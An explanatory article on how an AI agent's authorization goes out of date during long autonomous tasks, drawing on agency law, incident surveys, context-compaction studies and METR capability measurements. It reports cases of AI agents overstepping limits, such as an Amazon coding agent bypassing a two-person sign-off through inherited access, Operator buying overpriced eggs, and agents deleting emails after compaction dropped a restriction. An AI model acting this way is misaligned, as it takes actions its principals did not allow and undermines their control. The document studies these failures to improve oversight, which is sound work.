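# Out-of-date authorizations in long-running autonomous AI tasks

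## What makes an authorization out of date?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, moving files, sending messages or spending money. It chooses its own steps towards a goal set by a person. Some tasks now run for hours or days, so the agent may act long after it was given permission to start.

The vocabulary for such cases comes partly from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and partly from computer security. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Security writers often use the word more broadly. For example, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts five layers of principal, from the human user down to the software tools that execute a request. A grant, also called a "mandate"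 or "authorization", is the permission a principal gives for a task, with its limits. Its scope is the actions, resources, spending and time it covers. A credential is the password, key or token that gets the agent into a system. It identifies the program making a request, but whether that program should take a given action for a given person depends on the grant.

Expiry ends a grant at a set time, or after a set number of uses or amount spent, without anyone having to act. The principal can also revoke a grant before it expires. But a long task leaves queued jobs, scheduled jobs and sub-tasks on other machines, and according to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), some of these can still take effect after someone has stopped the main program or cancelled its token.

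An authorization is out of date, or stale, if it has not expired and nobody has withdrawn it, but the principal would refuse or change it if asked now with knowledge of the facts. Because the test is what the principal would say if asked, a grant can go stale without the principal knowing that anything has changed. One part can go stale while the rest stays sound, and a grant can be stale from the start if the principal didn't know a fact that would have changed the decision. Age alone does not make a grant stale. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp), a draft from an industry body for digital identity, argues that a grant should end when the reasons for it end, and treats a time limit as a practical control that shortens the period in which anyone can use a stale grant.

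Software rarely keeps track of those reasons. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for revoking it dynamically or letting it expire.

### A database migration

On Monday at 09:00 a manager tells an agent to copy the company's customer records to a new database, check the copies and delete the originals. The agent may spend at most $4,000 and must finish by Thursday at 17:00 (hour 80 of the task). On Tuesday at 14:00 (hour 29) the company's lawyers forbid deleting the records. The agent plans to delete the originals on Wednesday at 21:00 (hour 60).

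At hour 60, the grant still has 20 hours to run. It covers deletion, which the manager explicitly requested. Assuming the agent has also stayed within its budget, a check of the action against the grant would find nothing wrong. But no manager who knew about the lawyers' order would give that instruction on Wednesday evening. The manager would still want the copying and checking done, so only the authorization to delete is out of date.

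What ought to happen next depends on who knows what, so the case has three variants.

- The agent has read the lawyers' notice, perhaps because it arrived in a mailbox or ticket queue that the agent consults for the task. Everything needed to spot the conflict is in its hands.
- Only the manager knows of the notice. The old database looks exactly as it did on Monday, and however carefully the agent inspects it, it will find no reason to stop.
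- The manager has left the company and nobody has taken over the task. An agent that pauses to ask gets no answer, and no one is watching who might think to revoke the grant.

The difference between the first two also matters in law, because a human agent's authority can depend on what the agent has notice of.

Programmers call the general form of this problem "time of check to time of use". MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in its public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks the state of a resource before using it, when the state can change in between and invalidate the check. For example, a program with full system privileges confirms that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. An attacker who replaces the file with a link to another file between the two steps can make the program alter a file the user had no right to change. In the database task,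 the check is the manager's approval at hour 0 and the use is the deletion at hour 60. MITRE's advice includes shortening the gap between check and use and locking the resource before the check. Shortening the gap carries over to grants fairly well, but locking does not, since a company cannot halt its legal department's work for four days.

### What can change, and who hears of it first

Some of the facts behind an authorization are in the systems where the agent works, so the agent is well placed to learn of a change first. For example, new orders might arrive in the old customer table after the agent has copied it, and deleting the table would then lose them. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test of 66 realistic user tasks around this kind of fault, in which an agent validates a file or a service's reply that then changes before the agent relies on it. Santos-Grueiro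 (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected security advisories for products with this fault, in which a user approved a script and the agent ran it after someone had rewritten it, or a user approved a working directory and a link then changed to point somewhere else.

Other facts arise elsewhere in the organisation, such as the lawyers' order. The lawyers know about it first, then whoever they tell, and the agent learns of it only if somebody passes it on or the notice is posted somewhere the agent reads.

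A change in the principal's wishes is harder still to see from outside. The principal knows first and, until the principal speaks, is the only one who knows. Even a recorded change can be invisible. In one set of Santos-Grueiro's experiments the agents had ordinary tools for reading the state of a task. Those tools could reveal that a document had moved to a new version or that a required step was unfinished, but they could not reveal that an owner had withdrawn approval. That took a notice or a separate query about the approval itself. (Strictly, a withdrawn grant is a revoked one and no longer merely outdated, though an agent that has not heard will treat it the same way.)

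Principals can also lose the capacity to confirm a grant. Bucci and colleagues distinguish five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. A relative, doctor or colleague is likely to notice an impairment before the impaired person does. The departed manager fits none of the five states, being healthy and reachable but no longer entitled to decide about the records. The personnel department probably knew about the departure before anyone connected with the migration did. The departure alone does not settle whether the grant is outdated, because the company may still want the new database, but the person who could have confirmed this is gone.

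An authorization can go out of date when the task reaches a new stage. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to publishing its changes on a remote server. The model, its tools and its instructions stay the same, but the next action has much more serious consequences. A user who clicked "allow" while the agent was fixing a test may never have thought about publication. The agent, or the software that runs it, can detect the new stage before the user does. In the database task, reaching the deletion stage would not by itself make the authorization out of date, because the manager's instruction on Monday named the deletion. If the instruction had been "move the customer records over", with full access to both databases, it would be much less clear that the manager had considered an irreversible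 step.

Lastly, the agent itself may change, through new tools, new memory or a new model. Zhang and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to diagnose a failing test. It stores some untrusted output as a rule for later use, replaces a local test routine with one that calls a remote service, and hands the next phase to a second agent. If the original permission carries over, the system that holds it is now rather different from the one the user judged. The software's operator will usually be the first to know about a new model or tool, and changes to memory may appear only in the system's own records, if it keeps any, so the principal may well be the last to find out. Zhang and Zhang's argument is formal, and they have not measured how often such changes make a grant out of date. Not every change does, but some might be grounds for suspending a grant until someone has reviewed it.

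The person who can revoke an authorization is the first to know it is out of date only when the reason is their own change of mind. In the other cases, the news has to reach them, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

### Exceeding, forgetting and leftover credentials

An agent exceeds its grant when it goes beyond limits that the principal still stands by, for example by spending $5,000 on the migration or deleting the billing records along with the customer records. Nothing has to change for this to happen. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. That case comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 695 reported incidents from two public repositories. The paper labels 261 of them "boundary violation", meaning that the agent went further than the user understood the task to allow,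 and 44 "overextension of delegated authority", meaning that a permission lasted longer or extended further than the purpose it was given for.

The second label includes outdated grants but is broader. It covers Microsoft's Copilot returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. It also covers an Amazon coding agent that bypassed a two-person sign-off because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which looks more like authority the agent was never meant to have. The distinction is clearer in Santos-Grueiro's advisories, which include 17 flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the agent could do something the approval never covered, and nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other 5, the approval stayed in effect after something it depended on had changed.

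Both collections contain more cases of agents exceeding an authorization than of agents acting on an outdated one, but neither measures how often either problem occurs in use. Cases involving outdated authorizations may be underreported, because they do not leave the mismatch between what the user approved and what happened that overstepping does. When an agent deletes the records at hour 60, for example, the log shows that the user approved the deletion.

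Forgetting is nearly the reverse of staleness. The limit still holds and the principal still wants it, but the agent has lost it. This happens because a model can take in only so much text at once, so on long tasks the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, in a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to delete, but not to act until the user told it to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it was prompted to continue without being given permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Restrictions seem especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how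 to work and what to leave alone six times more often than instructions about what to build.

The two faults need different remedies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept the user's restrictions in a separate list and attached them to each summary, which preserved over 90 percent of them. A list like that would preserve an outdated grant just as reliably. The two faults can also combine. If the agent reads the lawyers' notice at hour 29 and compaction drops it at hour 45, then by hour 60 the first variant of the database case closely resembles the second.

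A leftover credential still works after the job it was granted for is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. The agent starts with access to only the first file. When it needs the second, it asks for and receives temporary permission to read and edit it. Once the tests pass, a monitoring program withdraws that permission, and a later attempt to reuse it fails. In trials, the monitor refused all ten such attempts, while a comparison system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them allowed all ten.

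When credentials are not withdrawn after their purpose has ended, the token is still valid and the check still passes. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution." Kolhe (2026), writing in *AI Security* from a company that sells identity software, imagines an auditor asking why an agent reached customer data on day 45 when its task had ended on day 10. The agent's token was good for 90 days, but that does not justify the access. Cancelling credentials as soon as a task closes would prevent this, but it would not save the customer records at hour 60, when the task is still open and the agent needs its access to finish the work.

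## When does agency law end an agent's authority because the facts have changed?

Under American law, changed facts can end a human agent's authority before any deadline passes and without anyone revoking it. At hour 60 of the database migration, a check of the grant would find no problem with deleting the records. If the company had given the job to a human agent, a court would also consider what that person had learned since Monday.

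The rule is § 3.09(2) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), actual authority ends once changed circumstances should lead the agent to "reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to further action. Actual authority is the power a human agent has because of what the principal has conveyed to that agent. (Whether software can be an agent in law is a separate question.)

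A Restatement sets out, as numbered rules with comments and examples, law that American judges have made case by case. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, not a legislature, so a rule in a Restatement binds a court only if the courts of that jurisdiction have adopted it. Judges still often rely on it. The Institute's notice *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports that a federal appeals court applied the third Restatement as the federal common law of agency in a case about telephone marketing. Its *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports that another federal appeals court used the comments on scope of authority when deciding whether homeowners were bound by terms printed on packages of shingles that their roofers had opened. Neither report mentions § 3.09(2), so they are evidence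 of the Restatement's general standing but not of how courts treat this rule. State statutes also take precedence over the Restatement. For example, the Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency* lists five events, including the end of the agency's term and the "extinction" of its subject, but has no general clause about changed facts.

### What the human agent has notice of

The wording of § 3.09(2) is close to the definition of an outdated grant, but under § 3.09(2) authority ends only if the *agent* should conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A grant can therefore be outdated for days while a human agent still has authority, because no sign of the change has reached the agent.

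A Massachusetts case shows how little it can take to give an agent notice. In November 1990 Francis Gagnon, aged 85, signed a power of attorney, which allowed his daughter Joan Coombs to act in his name and sell any of his land. The following February he signed a revocation, but nobody told her. On December 5, 1991 he agreed to sell his 184-acre farm for $750,000, with the sale to close in January, and later that month he told her about the agreement. On December 26 she used the power of attorney to transfer the farm to an irrevocable trust, with herself as sole trustee. The trial judge upheld the transfer, partly because she had sworn that she had no "actual knowledge" of any revocation.

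The state's Appeals Court reversed the decision in *Gagnon v. Coombs* (1995). Judge Laurence wrote that the daughter's sworn statement did not matter, because notice includes what an agent should have inferred. She knew of the contract, and should have known that her father wanted to complete the sale himself and would not have agreed to lose it. The opinion relied on § 134 of the second Restatement (1958). Under that section, an agent has notice that authority has ended if the agent knows, has reason to know, should know or has been told of an event from which it is reasonable to infer that the principal does not consent, or "would not if he knew the facts."

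On this reasoning, Gagnon's daughter lost her authority over the farm because of the contract he told her about, not because of the February revocation, which he had kept from her. She remained his agent in other matters, much as the migration agent can lose authority to delete while keeping authority to copy.

The case is a weaker guide to an innocent agent's position. The new fact was the principal's own act, which the court treated as an implied revocation. Coombs had also virtually admitted that she meant to block the sale. And the court held that she would have had to return the farm even with her authority intact, because she had acted against her father's interests and for her own benefit.

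### Reading Monday's instruction on Wednesday

Under two other sections of the third Restatement, a court judges an agent's authority as of when the agent acts or decides how to act. Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority only if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) reproduces in full, extends authority to whatever the principal's words designate or imply, and to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives "when the agent determines how to act."

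Section 2.02 then explains what makes an understanding reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal meant by the instructions, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should read them as a reasonable person in its position would in context, which includes the agent's duty of loyalty and any circumstances of which it has notice. The agent's view of the principal's *objectives* must fit what the principal has conveyed and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which the agency began. So the agent reads the instructions in light of current facts but takes their purpose largely from the start of the job. In the migration, the purpose is still to move the company to a new database, but the lawyers' order changes what a reasonable person would take "delete the originals" to permit on Wednesday.

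Section 2.01 would resolve many changed-facts cases by itself. An agent has actual authority only while reasonably believing that the principal agrees, so that authority ends when the agent should conclude that the principal no longer does.

Deciding and acting usually happen together, but an agent can arrange an act in advance. Suppose a human agent books a shredding firm on Monday for Wednesday and hears on Tuesday that the papers must be kept. The decision was sound when the agent made it, but the wording of the two sections does not settle whether the "action" is the booking or the shredding. An agent who hears the news and could still cancel should probably be treated as making a new decision by letting the booking stand. An AI agent's queued and scheduled jobs would raise the same difficulty.

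An agent can also err by stopping too readily. Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. A human agent would breach the first duty by deleting records despite good reason to stop, and the second by abandoning the job over a groundless worry. Section 3.09(2) sets the standard of a reasonable conclusion, without a numerical threshold for how sure the agent must be.

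### Expiry, revocation, death and incapacity

Sections 3.06 to 3.10 list the other ways actual authority ends, and several also depend on what the agent has notice of.

| What happens | Section | When the authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed term runs out | 3.09(1) | At the agreed point |
| The principal revokes, or the agent resigns | 3.10(1) | When the other party has notice |
| An individual principal dies | 3.07(2) | When the agent has notice of the death |
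| An individual principal loses capacity | 3.08(1) | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found it |
| A principal that is an organisation ceases to exist, starts winding up or has its powers suspended | 3.07(4) | When that happens, unless other law provides otherwise |
| A principal that is an organisation loses capacity to do an act | 3.08(3) | When that happens, for that act |
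| The agent dies | 3.07(1) | At death |
| Circumstances change | 3.09(2) | When the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent |

Section 3.06 also leaves room for statutes to end authority in other circumstances.

Where the parties have set no term, authority lapses after a reasonable time, according to a comment to § 3.09 that Open Casebook summarises. In the casebook's example, a property agent hired with no time limit to find a shop buys one after ten years without contact, and the purchase does not bind the principal. The purchase would bind the principal if the agent had sent weekly emails throughout, even if the principal had deleted them unread. Routine progress reports can apparently keep an old authority in force even when nobody reads them, which is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on status messages for oversight.

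The older law was harder on agents who didn't know that circumstances had changed. Williston's *The Law Of Contracts* reported that a principal's death seemed to end the agent's power even if neither the agent nor the person dealing with the agent knew of it, though several courts had softened the rule because of the hardship it caused. The principal's bankruptcy also ended authority, apparently without notice, but insanity ended it only on notice. Even the first two Restatements required no notice when a court had formally found the principal incapacitated, according to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* The third Restatement requires notice for both death and incapacity when the principal is an individual. An agent out of contact with such a principal is therefore less likely now to lose authority without any way of knowing.

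People often appoint an agent in case they become unable to manage their own affairs, so the law allows durable powers of attorney, which the principal's incapacity does not end. Under § 3.08(2), a written document can give an agent authority that begins when the principal loses capacity, or that continues despite the loss, even after a court has declared the principal incapable. This exception does not extend to death, and other changes can still end some or all of the agent's authority. Gagnon's power of attorney was durable, but it stopped covering the farm once his daughter knew about the sale.

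A durable power of attorney is the nearest legal model for authority meant to last while the principal cannot answer. The principal must create it in writing while still able to. Once the principal loses capacity, applying § 3.09(2) becomes more speculative, because the agent can only infer from the principal's earlier words and conduct what the principal would now accept.

### Price changes, fires and authority that comes back

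Most changes that make a job unwelcome are more ordinary than death or incapacity. Under § 108 of the second Restatement, an agent's authority ended or was suspended when the agent had notice of a change and should have inferred from it that the principal, if aware of it, would not consent. Section 109 applied this rule to changes in value and business conditions. In the standard illustration, an owner tells an agent to sell land at a certain price, and the land's value then jumps. The agent has still been told to sell at that price, but should realise that the owner set it when the land was worth much less.

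Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a similar example: a principal wants an agent to buy silver, and the price doubles overnight. Doubling is an easy case, but a rise of 5 percent is harder, since someone who names a price usually expects the market to move a little. If the principal has said that price swings should not stop the purchase, the agent has good reason to think it still has authority to buy after the price changes.

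Suspension is useful because some changes are temporary. Under § 108 of the second Restatement, authority could revive when the old conditions returned, so if silver fell back the next morning, the agent might be free to buy again. Section 3.09(2) of the third Restatement mentions only termination. An agent could argue that the original instruction again supports the reasonable belief about the principal's wishes that § 2.01 requires, but that is less secure than an express rule on revival. If the lawyers lifted their order on Thursday at 09:00, eight hours before the migration grant expired, the authority to delete might revive automatically under the second Restatement, but a careful human agent would ask for it again under the wording of the third.

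An agent's authority can also end when the property it concerns is destroyed. In *Cox v. Bowling* (1893), an owner had promised a broker $100 for finding a buyer for a house and lot at $2,500. The broker found a man who would not pay that much, and the talks ended. A fire then destroyed the house, and a few days later the owner sold the same man the bare lot for $2,000. The broker sued for a commission and won at trial, but the Missouri Court of Appeals reversed, holding that such a material change in the property amounted to a revocation of the broker's authority.

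The broker had done nothing on the owner's behalf after the fire, so the court had little need to consider what he knew or should have concluded, and it did not. The dispute was about money for a sale he had not arranged, and the court doubted that he would have earned a commission even if there had been no fire. *Cox* supports the rule that authority to sell a house does not extend to the empty lot, but it is of little help with an agent who acts without knowing that the house is gone.

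A less dramatic change can also end an agent's authority. In a case decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1965), a broker wrote a letter on behalf of a landowner several days after she had contracted to sell the land to other people. The court held that the trial judge could reasonably have found that the broker's authority, if any, ended when the land was no longer for sale. Because the court left that finding to the trial judge, the ruling does not mean that such a contract always ends a broker's authority.

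Some very large changes do not end an agent's authority. Chest of Books' *Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance* quotes the US Supreme Court's decision in *Williams v. Paine*, in which an army lieutenant and his wife gave someone a power of attorney over land in Washington in 1859. The land was not sold until late 1864 or early 1865, during the Civil War. The Court refused to hold that the outbreak of war automatically revokes every agency. Whether it does depends on the circumstances and on the agency's purpose. The couple had wanted money for vacant land on which the taxes were a burden, and a war does not obviously remove that reason for selling.

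### Why the present facts count

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the third Restatement's chief drafter, explains these rules by the nature of the agency relationship. DeMott sees an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other people with duties of loyalty, such as trustees, act as substitutes and decide what would best serve the person they look after. An agent has to work out what the principal would wish, and the principal can send new instructions at any time. The agent therefore has to treat an earlier instruction as part of a continuing relationship and interpret it faithfully when the time comes to act.

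The same feature makes agency a weak way to bind one's future self. Suppose an investor tells a broker in January to sell certain shares if they fall below $20, and to ignore any later plea to keep them. In March the shares fall below $20, and the investor asks the broker not to sell. Under § 3.10(1), this revocation takes effect once the broker has notice of it, regardless of any agreement between them. Under the second Restatement's comments, which Judge Laurence quotes in *Gagnon*, the agent must obey even if the principal's change of mind breaches their contract, though the principal may owe damages.

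The main exception is a "power given as security", which protects someone other than the principal. Under §§ 3.12 and 3.13, such a power normally survives revocation and loss of capacity because it secures a debt or another interest. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell pledged goods if the loan goes unpaid. A principal's wish to be bound by an earlier decision is not such an interest, so even if the migration manager had written "delete the originals whatever I say later", the manager could still have canceled the deletion on Tuesday.

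An irrevocable trust can be permanent in a way that agency is not. Judge Laurence counted this permanence against Coombs's transfer because it would have prevented her father from ever regaining control of the farm.

### Telling the principal, and waiting for an answer

An agent often learns of a change before the principal does. The second Restatement's § 381, also quoted in *Gagnon*, required an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on relevant information if the agent had notice that the principal would want it. The duty did not cover information the agent could not share without breaking a superior duty to someone else. Open Casebook lists a similar duty of disclosure under the third Restatement.

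The duty matters even when authority has not ended. A rise in the price of silver may be too small for the agent to conclude that the principal would call off the purchase, but large enough that the principal would want to know about it. Coombs breached this duty too. She did not tell her father about the trust or how it would affect his sale, and the court held that she should have told him even if the power of attorney literally allowed the transfer.

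Under section 665 of the German Civil Code, an agent may depart from the principal's instructions when the circumstances justify assuming that the principal would approve if they knew the facts. But the agent must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous. Section 665 covers unpaid mandates to handle another person's affairs, and section 675 extends it to paid work of that kind.

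The German and American rules use almost the same hypothetical question for different purposes. The American rule, section 3.09(2), takes away authority to do what the principal once asked for, while the German rule, section 665, allows the agent to do something else. In the silver example, an American agent who should realise that the buyer would no longer want the metal has lost the authority to buy it. A German agent who thinks the client would prefer gold may switch, but ordinarily only after telling the client and waiting for a reply. If ice is about to block the only road to a warehouse, a German agent with orders to move the goods tomorrow might move them today without waiting for a reply.

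German law also separates the mandate from the power to bind the principal to outsiders, so § 665 determines what the agent may do under the mandate, not whether an outsider can hold the principal to a deal. The American rule on actual authority has no built-in waiting period, but an agent who has lost authority and still wants to go ahead must in practice get fresh permission.

### The migration with a human agent

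Suppose a human contractor is doing the migration and read the lawyers' notice on Tuesday. The contractor's authority to delete very probably ended then, while the authority to copy and check continued. The manager's express request for deletion would not preserve the authority to delete, because no reasonable person would think on Wednesday that the company still wanted the deletion. If the company has also designated the lawyers to give the contractor instructions, their notice is itself an order that § 8.09(2) requires the contractor to obey, and the contractor need not guess what the manager would say. Either way, the contractor should tell the manager.

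Small changes to these facts make the answer less certain. If the notice sat unopened in a shared mailbox, the contractor might still have had reason to know of it, depending on whether checking that mailbox was part of the job. If the notice said only "keep the customer records", the contractor might think that verified copies in the new database were enough. Forgetting the order by Wednesday would probably not excuse a contractor who read it on Tuesday, because under § 134 being told of the event is enough for notice.

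When only the manager knows of the order, the contractor still has authority. The manager has said nothing that could count as a revocation under § 3.10, and the contractor has seen nothing that would support a conclusion under § 3.09(2). The contractor therefore has actual authority to delete the records at hour 60, although the grant has been outdated for 31 hours. Other clues could end that authority. If the contractor knew that a customer had sued the company over those records, a court might find that the contractor had reason to suspect the lawyers would want them kept. The Restatement's text does not specify how strong such a clue must be, which is a question of fact.

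The manager's departure is the hardest variant to decide. The contractor's principal is most naturally the company, because the manager spoke for it. The company still exists, so § 3.07 does not apply, and the resignation by itself gives little reason to think the company has changed its mind about the database. A contractor who has heard nothing of the lawyers' notice still has authority to delete the database, but one who has also read the notice has lost that authority, whether or not anyone answers.

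In a case between those two, the contractor might have heard a rumour of a legal problem, written to the manager and received no reply. The rumour is a reason for doubt, but perhaps not enough to *conclude* that the company would refuse. Section 3.09(2) has no intermediate state for this case. Suspension under the second Restatement would fit better, but it too depends on an inference that the principal would not consent. The duty to inform would require reasonable efforts to find someone else at the company. If the contractor wanted to keep the originals despite the instruction, § 665 would require notifying the company and waiting for its decision. That section makes an exception for danger but sets no fixed time after which silence counts as an answer.

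If the manager had been a sole trader who stopped answering, the contractor would have no colleague to ask. Because the trader had not died, lost capacity or revoked anything, the authority to delete would last until the agreed expiry at hour 80, unless the silence itself gave the contractor reason to conclude that the trader no longer wanted the work done.

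## How does longer autonomous work increase the risk?

An authorization is very unlikely to go out of date during a two-minute job. During the 80-hour database migration, or any task on which an agent works for days without hearing from its principal, there is time for a legal order, a resignation or a change of plan to make the authorization out of date. How often people delegate such tasks depends partly on what agents can do. The best-known measurements of agents' abilities come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

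### METR's time horizons

An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR gives the system tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can. METR then fits a curve to the system's success rate, which falls as the human time rises, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

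METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. According to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is less than fourfold annual growth.

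The work-week figure is rough. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks, that METR had often guessed how long those took humans instead of measuring it, and that the best models were already completing most of the available tasks. METR warned on its results page that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable on that set of tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

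METR also tested the models on work that a computer cannot check, and they did worse on it. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where software can mark each attempt automatically, and cannot easily do the same for judgment. Whether a manager would still want the customer records deleted on Wednesday looks more like a matter of judgment. An agent that can do a week of engineering unaided may therefore be much less able to tell when its instructions have gone out of date.

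### Disputes over the numbers

One criticism of METR's method is that it assumes multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes the task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

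The human times behind METR's time horizons are also uncertain. METR averages the attempts in which a person succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post of November 29 (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time too, but this has not been tested.

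Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that test tasks are tidier than work. Naam took horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, for tasks that the AI completes 80 percent of the time, and compared them with figures at the same success rate that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general index of AI capability into hours and is not METR's own measurement. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that models fell short on ordinary work. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks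 its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

If Naam is right, people should be checking on agents more often than METR's chart suggests. If they do, their grants would have less time to go out of date between checks. A grant also ages just as fast whether an agent spends ten hours failing at a task or succeeding.

### Human hours and clock hours

A principal could not predict how long an agent will run from even a perfectly accurate time horizon, because time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and look up less.

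An employee who starts a 40-hour task at 09:00 on Monday and keeps office hours would finish at 17:00 on Friday, when the grant is 104 hours old. An agent working at the employee's speed but without breaks would finish at 01:00 on Wednesday. At five times that speed it would finish at 17:00 on Monday, and at forty times, at 10:00 on Monday. The lawyers' order on Tuesday afternoon would come too late to affect either of the faster agents, because both would have finished while the grant was still up to date.

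An agent can also run for much longer than its time horizon. Even one with a modest horizon can work through small jobs for a month. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because none is harder than a one-hour task. But an authorization to work through all thousand could still go out of date before the agent finished.

The best public measurements of run time come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic timed each "turn", from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were growing. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat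 from mid-January, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and because people had returned from holiday projects to more closely defined work.

The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic attributed it partly to users' growing trust and ambition. Newer users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than users were giving them.

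These figures are almost a year old and cover one product, used mostly by programmers at their keyboards. Even then, Anthropic noted that some multi-agent systems ran for hours. OpenAI's newer figures measure the amount of work agents do, not the time between contacts. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. That could mean a few agents running for a long time or many running briefly.

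An authorization can also be much older than the current turn. If a user approves a plan in the morning and then answers small questions about it all day, the approval may be eight hours old even though no turn lasted more than ten minutes. Each answer gives the user a chance to mention that something has changed, but they may not think to do so.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that changes big enough to make a grant outdated arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that none arrives in a very short interval of length d is about 1 − λd. Multiplying that chance over all the intervals in a run of t hours gives e^(−λt), so the chance of at least one relevant change by hour t is

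1 − e^(−λt).

The results below use λ = 0.005, or one relevant change every 200 hours on average. The last column is an average over all runs, including those in which nothing changes, and assumes the agent keeps working to the end.

| Run time | Chance of at least one relevant change | Average time worked under an outdated grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 9 seconds |
| 8 hours | 3.9% | 9 minutes |
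| 60 hours | 26% | 8 hours |
| 80 hours | 33% | 14 hours |
| 30 days | 97% | 22 days |

The expected time worked under an outdated grant, shown in the last column, grows much faster than the run time. For short runs it is roughly λt²/2, where λ is the rate of changes and t is the run time, because a longer run makes a change more likely and leaves more time to work after it. Going from 8 hours to 80 multiplies the chance of a change by about eight, but it multiplies the expected time worked under an outdated grant by almost ninety.

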